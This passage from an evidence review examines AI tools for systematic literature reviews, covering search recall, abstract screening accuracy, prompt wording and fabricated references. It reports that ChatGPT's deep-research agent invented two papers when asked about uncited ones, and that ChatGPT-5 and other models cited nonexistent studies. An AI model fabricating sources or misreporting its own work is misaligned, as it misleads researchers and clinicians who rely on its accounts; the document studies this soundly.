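| Elicit | 39.0% | 48.3% | 60.3% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Consensus | 36.9% | 43.4% | – | – | – |
| OpenAlex, keywords | 28.6% | 36.4% | 47.4% | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| Google Scholar | 28.7% | 33.3% | 40.6% | 45.8% | 50.2% |
| Semantic Scholar | 25.4% | 31.1% | 39.7% | 46.5% | 53.5% |

Consensus returned at most 20 papers, so how it would compare beyond that is unknown. At ten results, Elicit leads Consensus by only about two points. Elicit did not test PubMed, the search engine most medical reviewers would use.

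Even the improved version of Elicit found 71% of the listed papers in 200 results, and going from 100 results to 200 added less than four points. This suggests that reaching 95% recall takes a much longer list. The comparison isn't exact, because BioASQ experts stop when they have enough papers. For a question about whether astronauts have a higher risk of cancer, they listed two, so a search that returned five other good papers would score zero. Cochrane reviewers try to list everything, so a system that finds good papers should score better against their lists.

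### What would settle the disagreement

Elicit has probably improved since Lau and Golder's test. It added keyword search in October 2025, raised the maximum number of papers it can gather from 500 to 40,000, and updated its semantic search again by July 2026. In March 2025, Elicit wrote that it expected users to start with papers found elsewhere and add to them with its search. Lau and Golder used Elicit as the only search, a harder task than the company then recommended.

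The published figures can't show how much of the difference comes from better software. To measure this, testers from outside the company would run the current version on the same reviews, both with the title and with a question written from the PICO. They would count every included study, with or without a DOI, and report recall at several depths, such as 100, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 papers, before and after screening. They would also run the reviews' own Boolean queries, so that readers could compare recall for the same amount of reading. They would remove papers published after each review's last search.

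Such a test would need only 50 reviews to estimate average recall to within about four points, if recall varies between reviews about as much as it did for Lau and Golder. Cochrane's own study of AI tools won't answer this question, because it covers screening and data extraction but not searching. Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, show that Cochrane ranked Laser AI and Nested Knowledge highest of the nine tools it shortlisted, which included Elicit.

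### Short answers to cardiology questions

In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) tested quick searches for about ten good papers, using four questions about cardiac resynchronisation therapy, a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. They included both broad and specific questions, and covered established and emerging topics.

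Between August 2025 and January 2026, the researchers put the four questions to the free versions of ChatGPT-5 (with web search), Elicit, Consensus and Scite, and also to PubMed. They gave each AI tool four wordings of every question and ran three queries in PubMed. They kept up to the first ten papers from each answer. Three heart-rhythm specialists then rated every paper from 0 to 3 without knowing which tool had found it, and a paper counted as relevant if its average was above 2.5. The specialists also rated the 59 studies included in four published systematic reviews, one for each question.

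ChatGPT-5 did best. A median of 90% of its papers were relevant, and 60% were among the dozen key references the specialists had chosen for each topic. Scite did worst, with 20% relevant and 10% among the key references. PubMed, Elicit and Consensus fell in between, although PubMed reached 90% relevance on one topic. Rewording a question made no significant difference.

The PubMed result is weak evidence of what a librarian would achieve. One of the "expert" queries was limited to randomised trials published in six leading journals up to 2006, and a reviewer would never stop after ten records. Di Febo and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, and their answer key pooled only the papers that the tools and the four reviews had supplied.

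Of the 59 studies in the four reviews, 26 did not appear in any tool's results. To test ChatGPT-5 more fairly, Di Febo and colleagues prompted it again for each review, specifying the review's end date and asking only for trials and cohort studies, in exactly the number the review had included. It found 25 of the 59, a recall of 42%.

Of its other 34 references, the specialists rated 12 as relevant, and ten did not exist. Overall, 36 of its 59 references (61%) were relevant, well below the 90% in the main test, most likely because a longer list requires the model to go beyond well-known papers.

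ChatGPT-5 does better when judged by the specialists' ratings than by the reviews' lists. The specialists rated only 42 of the 59 included studies as relevant, so expert judgement and a review's rules select different papers. Together, the reviews and ChatGPT-5 found 54 papers that the specialists considered relevant. The reviews found 78% of these and ChatGPT-5 found 67% (calculated from the published counts). The gap is modest for a reader who wants the papers a specialist would recommend, but a review team can't replace its search with a tool that misses 34 of 59 included studies.

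### ChatGPT deep research on dental implants

Deep-research agents search in many rounds, which might help them miss fewer papers. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT 4.1's deep-research mode with two reviewers searching PubMed by hand. On 6 May 2025, they gave ChatGPT a PICO question about AI in dental implantology, search terms, inclusion rules and an instruction to search PubMed for papers from 2020 to 2025. The reviewers searched with the same terms on the same day.

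The reviewers found 124 records and accepted 23. The agent reported 114 records and accepted 13 papers, but its report cited only 11. When asked about the other two, it made them up. All 11 real papers were also on the reviewers' list, which gives a recall of 47.8%. The agent took 19 minutes, including human checking, while the two reviewers spent 13 and 15 hours.

The true recall may be lower than 11 of 23 papers. Bencze and colleagues' totals imply that the agent missed 12 papers, but their topic-by-topic lists of missed papers contain 17 different ones. With 17 missed, recall would be 39%. Bencze and colleagues also count one of the agent's 11 papers as correct, although they describe it as ineligible because it mentions AI only in its introduction.

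It isn't clear how much of the loss happened during the search. If the agent's 114 records were all among the reviewers' 124, its search missed at most ten eligible papers, and it must have found and then rejected the others it lost. But the count of 114 comes from the agent's own text, and nobody could inspect its search. One person checked the agent's output, whereas two people did the manual search. The answer key is also weaker than a published review's because it covers only one database.

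### Deep-research agents outside medicine

Two larger tests, mostly outside medicine, suggest that low recall is common among such agents. For *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, which together cite 3,815 papers. In November and December 2025 they gave the surveys' topics to seven deep-research agents and counted how many of the cited papers each found.

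The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the survey's papers, and about 29% of the papers it listed were in the survey. Gemini found 15.2%, Grok 12.8%, and the other four less than 7% each. Over three runs o3 averaged 17.8%, so the 20.9% comes from one of its better runs. Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents different instructions. They told three of the weakest to list only papers with a preprint version, and their prompt for Gemini mistakenly described every topic as language-model alignment.

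They later repeated the test with newer models.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | Papers listed per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (late 2025) | 20.9% | 29.3% | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.8% | 13.7% | 94 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 25.1% | 8.0% | 171 |
| Kimi-K3 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 66 |

These three models are the most recent in any of the tests described here, but their recall is hardly better than o3's. Qwen3.8-Max listed almost five times as many papers as o3 but found only about two more of the 53. However, the agents in the new test received a neutral description of the topic instead of the survey's title, which may have made the task harder.

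A survey's citations, like other bibliographies, are a less exact standard for judging a search than a list of included studies, so TaxoBench probably underestimates how well an agent would do on a precise clinical question. It is better evidence about trends, and it shows little gain in recall from one generation of models to the next.

*SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests search agents in four fields, including healthcare. A model wrote each research question from a pair of recent papers that cite some of the same literature. The answer key consists of the two papers, which count double, and the references they share, and it averages about 11 papers for healthcare. With web search, the agents' recall on the healthcare questions ranged from 5.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 29.8% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. The full GPT-5 got 25.0%.

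The same agents did much better when the question described one particular paper, with clues such as its publication dates, its figures and the works it cites. On healthcare questions of this kind, GPT-5 named the right paper 79% of the time. But a review team needs to find every paper that meets its criteria, without knowing in advance what those papers are or how many exist.

Searching more often did not help much. On the single-paper questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran almost twice as many searches as GPT-5 but found about half as many papers across the four fields. Hu and colleagues suggest that the choice of queries matters more than their number.

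### Why the lists miss studies

The simplest cause is that the lists are short. Hu and colleagues found that an agent does better when it sees more search results. They connected an open agent, DR Tulu, to a fixed collection of healthcare papers, and it found 29.4% of the answer key with a keyword search that returned five papers at a time and 36.2% with one that returned ten. But asking for a longer list only partly helps, as Qwen3.8-Max's 171 papers show. Most of what an agent adds after the obvious papers is irrelevant, and some of ChatGPT-5's additions were invented.

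Poor ranking makes the limit worse. When Elicit returned 500 papers on vaping and left out 31 eligible reviews, it ranked hundreds of ineligible papers above them. A paper can closely resemble the question without meeting the review's eligibility rules. Agents also tend to write short strings of keywords, which suit a keyword search better than a semantic one. On healthcare questions that described a single paper, DR Tulu found 89% of the papers with a keyword search and 57% to 70% with two semantic searches. For open questions, the difference was small.

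Some tools also favour papers that many others have cited. In the cardiology test, the median paper from ChatGPT-5 had 130 citations, compared with 102 for Consensus, 97 for Elicit, 45 for Scite and 31 for PubMed. The papers from ChatGPT-5 and PubMed were about equally old, so age doesn't explain the difference. Di Febo and colleagues did not test the cause of this preference. One likely cause is that guidelines, news stories and other papers often mention famous trials, so both web search engines and a model's training data contain more about them. The preference suits a doctor who wants the landmark trials better than it suits a review team. It isn't absolute, since Elicit's four extra fertility trials were in journals that neither MEDLINE nor Embase covers.

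Elicit did not apply the date limit reliably. The physical-activity review covered studies from 2015 onwards, and Lau and Golder stated this in both the question and the screening criteria. Elicit still accepted nine older papers, almost a third of its list, and rejected three eligible ones because it could not determine when they were published. A database filter compares the year in each record with the year in the query, whereas Elicit's model assessed the date as one of several criteria that counted towards a total score. Because the list has a fixed length, older papers that get through the search may also displace eligible ones.

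The last cause is the collection a tool searches. Fifteen of the 91 studies that Elicit missed were not in Semantic Scholar, so rewording the question could not have found them. Five of the fifteen were on fertility treatment, and the fertility reviewers had found those five through sources including a Latin American database, trial registers, a specialised register of trials and the reference lists of other papers. Elicit has since added PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US trial register, which should close part of this gap. Di Febo and colleagues point out that their test can't separate the effect of a tool's collection from the effect of its ranking, and the same is true of most comparisons between products. Lau and Golder could separate the two because they looked up each missed study in the index.

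## Deciding which retrieved studies to include

An assistant can retrieve an eligible study and then exclude it during screening. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit retrieved 104 of the studies included in the four reviews, but its screening kept only 70 of them (67%). These figures leave out the 11 eligible studies that only Elicit found, because Lau and Golder could identify those only if Elicit had accepted them.

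### How a model screens a paper

The model receives the review's selection rules and a paper's title and abstract. It returns a yes or no, a label, or a score, and software keeps the paper if the result passes a threshold.

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records each step. For each abstract, the model writes a one-sentence reason that names the deciding rule, quotes the words it relied on, and picks one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". If the vitamin C review requires randomised trials in people with a cold, the model might label an abstract reporting a trial of ascorbic acid in 80 adults with "respiratory symptoms" as "uncertain", since the symptoms may not come from a cold. The software discards papers with either "exclude" label and sends the rest on for full-text reading. If it also discarded the uncertain papers,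 reviewers would read less but miss more eligible studies.

When Lau and Golder used Elicit's Review mode in early 2025, it checked each paper against every rule separately, then combined the results into a score that gave more weight to the more important rules. Elicit also set the threshold for inclusion. For the breast-reconstruction review, a paper had to score more than 4.8. Elicit rejected one study that met every rule because it scored 4.8, but accepted several others with the same score, perhaps because it compares more decimal places than it shows.

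Small differences in score therefore matter, and the scores were not stable. The physical-activity results contained one paper twice, with the same DOI. Elicit rejected the copy that scored 4.1 and accepted the one that scored 4.8.

Many of the 34 wrong rejections happened because the abstract left something out. Elicit turned down one fertility trial because it "doesn't explicitly report endometrial thickness, live births, adverse reactions" and several other outcomes. Another did not break down the types of pregnancy, and Elicit found a third unclear on outcomes and study design. Lau and Golder's question to Elicit listed seven outcomes, and few abstracts mention all seven. A human reviewer would normally get the full text before rejecting a trial over a missing outcome. It makes sense to leave outcomes out of the rules for a model that reads only abstracts, as librarians do in a Boolean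 query.

Elicit also found that badly written criteria cause many errors. In March 2025 it reported a test on 58 published reviews, in which its screening kept 93.6% of the relevant papers and rejected 62.8% of the irrelevant ones. The second figure is probably too high, because a language model had removed any irrelevant papers that seemed too relevant before the test. Elicit traced half of the wrong rejections to poor criteria generated by its own software, and estimated that correct criteria would raise the share of relevant papers kept to about 96%. Lau and Golder corrected the criteria by hand and still lost a third of the studies, although they lost only 11% for fertility treatment.

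### Studies that the model saw and left out

MetaSyn, the benchmark built from 422 reviews, shows how many papers are lost between the search and the final report. Xie and colleagues ran every system on the 86 test reviews, which had an average of about 20 correct papers each. Their best search method, trained on the included studies of other reviews, found an average of 84.2% of a review's correct papers in its first 100 results and 91.7% in its first 200. Those 200 results contained about 17 correct papers and 183 others. A standard keyword ranking found 64.6% in its first 100.

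Three models then received one prompt containing the titles, years and abstracts of all 200 papers, along with the review's eligibility rules and search dates. Each wrote a report listing the included papers. A fourth system, ProtoMA, screened the papers in a separate step before writing. Two deep-research agents ran their own searches in the same collection. The instructions did not limit the length of the list.

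| System | Correct papers it saw | Papers it listed | Recall of the list | Precision of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one prompt | 91.7% | 12.6 | 51.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM-5.1, one prompt | 91.7% | 12.0 | 51.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.4, one prompt | 91.7% | 10.2 | 48.4% | 76.5% |
| ProtoMA with GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 9.3 | 39.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-Researcher with GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 5.5 | 30.3% | 76.7% |
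| Open Deep Research with GPT-5.4 | – | 4.5 | 27.2% | 75.6% |

A reader who checked the agents' short lists would find that about three in four papers belonged there, but would have no sign that more than two thirds of the evidence was missing.

Giving the models more papers to choose from helped less than it should have. On a subset of 12 reviews, Xie and colleagues raised the number of papers GPT-5.4 received from 5 to 200. The share of the correct papers that the model received rose from 33% to 91%, but the share it included in its final list rose only from 17.5% to 36.5%. The list was slightly worse with 200 papers than with 100.

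ProtoMA lost 21% of the correct papers in its search and another 40% in its screening step. It may have lost some of the second group because it cut each abstract to the first 500 characters before screening, which is roughly 80 words and often leaves out the methods.

Xie and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 without the search step. They gave it only the correct papers for each review, so listing every paper would have scored 100%. GPT-5.4 listed 48.0%. Eight of its 86 reports listed none of the papers, and the other 78 listed about 53% on average.

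### Whether short lists are just a habit

One explanation is that models write reports of a customary length, with about ten references, regardless of how much evidence there is. This would greatly reduce recall in reviews with many studies.

To test this, Xie and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with a rule that uses no language model and lists the first few papers in the ranking. They put the correct papers at the top of the ranking and filled the remaining places with other search results.

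| Papers listed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 46.2% | 94.7% |
| First 9 | 66.3% | 87.0% |
| First 12 | 74.4% | 79.6% |
| First 19 | 85.3% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4, same ranking | 48.6% | 77.0% |

The three models wrote lists of about twelve papers. GPT-5.4's lists were a little shorter, at 10.2 papers with the normal ranking, and a fixed list of that length would have a recall of about 69%. The short length of its lists therefore accounts for roughly 30 of the 51 points that GPT-5.4 lost, and about 20 points need another explanation.

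We can't tell from precision whether GPT-5.4 also made errors of judgement. Simply stopping after about ten papers would have given a precision of roughly 84%, because some reviews have fewer than ten correct papers and wrong ones fill the remaining places. GPT-5.4's precision was a little lower, at 77.0%, but the benchmark scores a report with no references as zero, and a few such reports could account for the difference. But a habit of writing ten references doesn't explain the eight empty lists in the earlier test.

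Some of the 20 points may come from uneven list lengths. The fixed rule lists the same number of papers for every review, whereas a model may list 25 for one and none for the next. Uneven lists lower average recall even if the average length is the same.

List length matters more for the agents, since even five correct papers would cover less than half of an average review. But GPT-Researcher also improved from 30.3% to 48.8% when its searches returned the correct papers first, so poor searching caused part of its loss.

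Some omissions may be defensible, because the models that received everything in one prompt read only abstracts, while the reviewers had read the full papers. These models can't check the full text when an abstract is unclear, so they leave the paper out. This can't explain every omission, because the final lists from all twelve configurations together contained 75.7% of the correct papers. For many of the papers that one system left out, another found enough in the record to include them.

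### How many studies human screeners miss

A model that loses 10% of the eligible studies sounds unacceptable until one looks at people doing the same work. Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, describe a randomised trial from 2020 in which 280 people screened 2,000 abstracts from two reviews. A person working alone found 86.6% of the relevant studies and correctly rejected 79.2% of the others. Two people screening independently found 97.5%. (These researchers are not the Adam and colleagues who trained a query writer.)

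Results elsewhere vary with the task and the training. Cochrane Crowd is a platform where volunteers screen records. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review that its team keeps up to date, volunteers screened 10,198 records and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies (89%). The review covered unusual types of participant, and the training had only five practice records. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, volunteers wrongly rejected only four of 109 included studies.

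In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2024), Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues asked three researchers to repeat the screening for 23 Cochrane reviews on a sample of 800 records. The best of them found 77.5% of the included studies. The original reviewers knew the subject and what they had meant by their rules, but the three researchers had only the published rules, as a model does.

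Matching one human reviewer is a fairly low bar for a model, while matching two, the number Cochrane reviews use, is a high one. Average error rates also hide a difference between human and model mistakes. Two tired people seldom overlook the same abstract, so the second catches most of the first one's mistakes. But a model that misunderstands a rule can reject every study of a certain type, and running it again may repeat the mistake.

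### When a model misreads a rule

Devani and Fox tested two models on this task in *Evaluating ChatGPT and Claude for AI-Assisted Title/Abstract Screening*, prepared for a conference in November 2026. They work on reviews for health technology assessment, in which agencies judge whether a treatment is worth paying for. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 screened 992 references on cardiovascular disease, 98 of which human reviewers had accepted, by answering five questions about each.

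GPT-5.5 missed 84 of the 98 studies on its first attempt. It had classed 80 of them, all based on patient registries or databases, as not being about humans. Repeated runs gave identical results, so running the same model again would not have caught any of the missed studies. Claude missed 12 because it did not recognise national cardiac registries and administrative databases as eligible types of study.

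Devani and Fox then revised the instructions three times, which took about six hours of work.

| | Missed at first | Missed after three revisions | Irrelevant papers kept after three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84 of 98 | 6 of 98 | 575 of 894 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 98 | 0 of 98 | 312 of 894 |

After the revisions, a reviewer would still have to read 667 of the 992 papers that GPT-5.5 had screened, or 410 with Claude. Devani and Fox state that Claude's sensitivity was 100% throughout, but this contradicts the 12 misses they report for its first attempt, so the figure presumably refers to the later rounds.

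The revised scores are also optimistic because Devani and Fox found the errors by comparing the models' decisions with the human ones, then tested the new instructions on the same 992 references. A team starting a review has no human decisions to compare against, but it could get some by first screening a few hundred records by hand. Any sample with ten eligible registry studies would reveal a mistake as large as GPT-5.5's.

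### What the instructions change

Adam and colleagues tested the wording of instructions more broadly. They wrote 515 prompts and ran each with three open models on the titles and then the abstracts from four medical reviews, for a total of 12,360 runs. On average, the models found 83.6% of the studies the reviews had included, with a precision of 18.5%, and kept nearly two thirds of the irrelevant papers. The models were versions of Llama 3 and Mistral Large from 2024 or earlier, so the averages are a poor guide to current models, and the differences between prompts are more useful.

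Prompts that stated the review's inclusion and exclusion criteria raised the F1 score by 8 points but lowered recall by almost 5. The prompt with the highest recall described the model as a world-class clinical researcher and gave no rules except the reply format. It found 98.8% of the relevant studies, largely because it rejected only 8.7% of the irrelevant papers. Adam and colleagues calculate that, in a 67-week review with a fifth of the time spent on screening, this prompt would save about one week. The prompts with the best F1 would save more than eight weeks but miss 28% of the relevant studies.

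Zabaleta and Lin found a clear benefit from stating the inclusion criteria. In their SciLitBench tests, published in September 2026, 22 open models screened records for one review about automating literature reviews. Asking whether an abstract met the criteria raised the average F2 score by 17% over a general question, and asking for reasons to exclude as well raised it by 28.8%. Adding sample decisions to the prompt did not help overall. These gains are compatible with a fall in recall, since F2 can still rise if precision improves enough.

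Tests by Xue and colleagues from October 2026 show how this can mislead a reader. Their ReviewPilot system first has a model write detailed screening guidance for the review. They compared it with a single plain prompt on 5,614 records from reviews of Lassa, Nipah, SARS and Zika. Experts had included 854 of those records. ReviewPilot had the higher F1 with all three models. But these F1 scores average the results for included and excluded papers, and Xue and colleagues warn that such averages do not isolate the share of relevant studies found. Readers can calculate that share from two other figures they publish, the average of the recalls for included and excluded papers and the proportion of records kept.

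| Model | Plain prompt: recall | Plain prompt: records kept | ReviewPilot: recall | ReviewPilot: records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 91% | 35% | 89% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 95% | 45% | 87% | 26% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97% | 54% | 91% | 29% |

ReviewPilot had a better F1 than the plain prompt with every model, but it also missed more studies. With DeepSeek, it missed about 109 of the 854 studies, compared with about 42 for the plain prompt. Some teams would accept missing more studies to halve their reading, but they would need to know about it. Xue and colleagues refined ReviewPilot on the same records they used to test it, so it may do worse on a new review.

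When Xie and colleagues withheld the review's criteria in MetaSyn, GPT-Researcher's recall rose by 5.5 points and its precision fell by 5.3. GPT-5.4, working from one prompt, hardly changed. Detailed criteria seem to give models more reasons to reject a paper, and stricter selection suits a quick answer better than the first pass of a systematic review.

Reviewers can also combine several models' decisions by vote. Zabaleta and Lin kept a record if at least three of their five best configurations accepted it, or at least four of ten others chosen for high recall. This rule found every eligible paper in their test records with a precision of 27.5%, and reviewers then had to read about a tenth of the remaining 40,981 records. Accepting 98% recall would have raised precision to 41%.

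### Ranking papers instead of rejecting them

A team can have software rank the records from most to least likely to be eligible and then read down the list, so that the software never rejects a record outright. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested whether reviewers could stop before the end of the list. They repeated the searches of 25 recent Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025 version) rank the results. The prompt contained the review's PICO criteria and one example of an included trial. Only 1,123 of the 144,120 abstracts (0.8%) belonged to included studies.

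GPT-5 ranked 79.4% of the studies' main reports in the top 15% of abstracts, along with 65.1% of secondary reports, such as protocols and subgroup analyses. But to find every main report, a reviewer would have had to read past 89% of the abstracts, and past 96% to find the secondary reports too.

Sung and colleagues also tried ASReview, a free program that learns from the reviewer's decisions and keeps reordering the remaining records. For ten of the reviews, they read at most 500 abstracts per review, about 6% of the total, and found 89% of the included reports. ASReview seems to have done better than GPT-5, but the two tests covered different numbers of reviews, and a person's decisions guided ASReview throughout.

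Sung and colleagues conclude from these results that people still have to read every abstract. That follows only if the team must find every eligible study, which pairs of human screeners don't manage either. The more serious problem is that a team can't tell from the ranking where the last eligible study is, because the one at 89% looks like the irrelevant papers around it.

### Why precision depends on the mix of papers

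The best published scores for a commercial tool come from Tang and colleagues, the team from Elicit and Pfizer. For abstract screening they report a sensitivity of 96.9%, a specificity of 92.5% and a precision of 70.1%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that Elicit rejected. The sensitivity is close to the 97.5% for two human screeners. Tang and colleagues measured both figures on papers from 108 Cochrane reviews, with 931 relevant and 5,162 irrelevant, so 15% were relevant. Real searches usually have far fewer relevant papers, and precision falls with their share even if the tool works exactly as well:

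```
precision = relevant papers kept / (relevant papers kept + irrelevant papers kept)

relevant papers kept   = relevant papers × sensitivity
irrelevant papers kept = irrelevant papers × (1 − specificity)
```

If a search returns 10,000 records and 2% of them are relevant, Elicit keeps 96.9% of the 200 relevant papers (194) and 7.5% of the 9,800 irrelevant ones (735). Of the 929 papers it keeps, 21% are relevant.

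| Share of relevant papers among 10,000 | Relevant papers kept | Irrelevant papers kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3%, as in the test | 1,483 | 635 | 70% |
| 5% | 485 | 713 | 40% |
| 2% | 194 | 735 | 21% |
| 1% | 97 | 743 | 12% |

Elicit would still be useful if 2% of the abstracts were relevant, since it would cut the reading from 10,000 abstracts to 929 and miss six relevant studies. But a team that expected 70% precision would plan to read about 280.

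The calculation assumes that specificity stays the same, but it may not. Tang and colleagues had about 48 irrelevant papers per review, whereas a real search often returns thousands. If many of those are on very different subjects, Elicit should reject them more easily, and precision would fall less than calculated.

Sanghera and colleagues found that models were much less precise when relevant records were rare. In their sample of 800 records, about a third were relevant, and the best model and prompt reached a precision of 92.7%. They then ran the best prompt for each of five models on all 119,691 records from the 23 searches, of which about 0.2% were relevant. Precision fell to between 0.4% and 9.6%, so a reviewer would have to read between 10 and 250 papers to find each relevant one. Sensitivity stayed high, at 76% to 100%. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, but any model that wrongly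 includes some records will be less precise when relevant records are rarer.

The mix of relevant and irrelevant abstracts can also make a weak tool look good. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* tested a platform called ISLaR on 160 abstracts, 119 of them relevant. ISLaR wrongly accepted 17 of the 41 irrelevant abstracts, but its precision was still 86% because most of the abstracts were relevant. If only 2% had been relevant, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 4%.

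A low error rate among rejected papers can still mean many missed studies. When Zabaleta and Lin applied their voting system to the 40,981 remaining records, it rejected 36,816. They checked a random 500 of these and found two (0.4%) that should have gone on to full-text reading. At that rate, the system would have missed about 150 papers in total, compared with the 1,767 it found. Its recall would then be about 92%, although it had found every eligible paper in its test. Because the sample contained only two errors, the true number of missed papers could be anywhere from about 40 to 530.

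Full-text screening starts with a much higher share of relevant papers, because the earlier step has removed most of the irrelevant ones. The best model in SciLitBench, Llama 3.3-70B, found every eligible full text with a precision of 91%. Zabaleta and Lin had labelled 172 of the 200 test papers as eligible, so a program that accepted everything would also have had perfect recall, with a precision of 86%. Tang and colleagues report 99.5% sensitivity and 81.2% precision for Elicit on 377 full texts. These figures, together with its specificity of 70.1%, imply that more than half of the papers were relevant. Elicit accepted about three in ten of the papers that the Cochrane reviewers had read and rejected.

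## References that do not exist

An assistant can cite a paper that does not exist. The fabricated reference usually has authors, a title, a journal and a year, and often a DOI, so readers can seldom recognize it as fake by its appearance.

### How a model makes up a reference

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. If someone asks a chatbot without search for trials of vitamin C and colds, the chatbot has no list of papers to consult, so it writes text that looks like a typical reference. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes how models combine real author names, a plausible title and a prestigious journal or conference. Each part is likely on its own, but nothing in the process checks whether a paper with that combination exists.

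The same process produces a correct reference if it appeared often enough in the training data. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a finding that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 raises accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

Fabricated references are less common on well-studied topics. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 test in which GPT-4o wrote two short literature reviews on each of three mental disorders. The researchers looked up all 176 references. GPT-4o had fabricated 6% of those on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three. For binge eating disorder, the share was 17% in the general review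 and 46% in the one limited to digital treatments. For body dysmorphic disorder, the narrower review had a slightly lower share (24% against 32%). Each of these last four percentages comes from one review with 17 to 36 references, so the effect of narrowing the subject is uncertain.

Models also invent more references when asked for recent papers, which have had less time to accumulate in the training data. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for computer-science references, and the invented share rose from 28% of those dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared requests for "recent and influential" references with requests for "seminal and foundational" ones in four fields, including biomedicine. Asking for recent work raised the fabricated share by 19 percentage points overall, and the share rose for all ten models.

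When a user asks again, a model tends to repeat the references it remembers and change the ones it invented. In Naser's test of ten models, 95.6% of the references given by at least three models were real. Models are more likely to agree on famous papers, though, so a user who keeps only the repeated references will also discard real but obscure ones.

### How to check whether a reference exists

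Looking up a DOI takes seconds, but it can make a fabricated reference look real or a real one look fabricated. Of the fabricated references in the GPT-4o reviews, 33 had a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to a real paper on an unrelated subject. A reader who only checks that the link opens would accept all 21. Of the real references' DOIs that Linardon and colleagues could check, 38% were wrong, so a dead link doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated.

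A title search is more reliable. Linardon and colleagues first searched Google Scholar for the whole reference, then the authors, then the title. If that failed, they repeated the search in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat, a library catalogue. Finally, they looked through the journal issue in which the paper should have appeared and searched the publisher's website.

Checking the journal matters because Google Scholar also lists works found only in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues found a reference to a hardware security paper that was listed this way and cited by several papers. The journal's archive contained no such paper, and the volume and page numbers didn't fit that year's issues.

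Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for searching for it. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with web search switched on. The models judged 38% correctly on average and GPT-5 judged 36% correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

### Faulty or fabricated

Many references fall between correct and invented, and testers classify them differently. Suppose a model cites a real vitamin C trial with the right authors but the wrong year and one wrong word in its ten-word title. Linardon and colleagues would call it a real reference with errors. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, would call it "partially correct" and count it as real.

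*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) scores references from 0 (correct) to 3 (completely fabricated). On that scale, this reference would score 2, for a major error. It would count toward the paper's "hallucination" rate, which covers any inaccuracy, but not toward its fabrication rate.

Naser's software would class the same reference as hallucinated. It gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and accepts references that score at least 80. The cited and actual titles share nine of their eleven distinct words, which earns 49 points. The matching authors add 20 and the wrong year adds none, for a total of 69.

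This rule probably makes Naser's rates too high. A model with web search checked 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. It also found that eight of 75 lower-scoring references were real. Naser still calls the rates conservative.

The rates from *GhostCite*, Naser and the medical studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. *AI misuse of retracted literature*, a test of three chatbots on stem-cell research, counts five fabricated articles for ChatGPT-4o across 93 questions, but some of them had an incomplete version of a real paper's title. A librarian might have traced those and called them faulty rather than fabricated.

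### Models without search, from 2023 to 2026

The most often quoted figure for fabricated references comes from models that are several generations old. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short papers on 42 subjects, from e-cigarettes to Stonehenge. They checked 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%.

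Seifi and Seyfi ran a comparable test on 10 March 2026. They asked three chatbots for ten papers published since 2020 on each of ten subjects in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries or strokes. They switched search off and told the models not to fabricate anything.

| Model, without search | References with any error | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
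| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

GPT-5.3 fabricated a larger share of its references than GPT-4 had three years earlier, but its test was harder. Seifi and Seyfi asked for recent papers in a narrow specialty, whereas Walters and Wilder chose mostly broad subjects. The 2026 test is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because search was turned off and most people would leave it on.

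Newer models in a family don't always fabricate fewer references. In Naser's test, the fabrication rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

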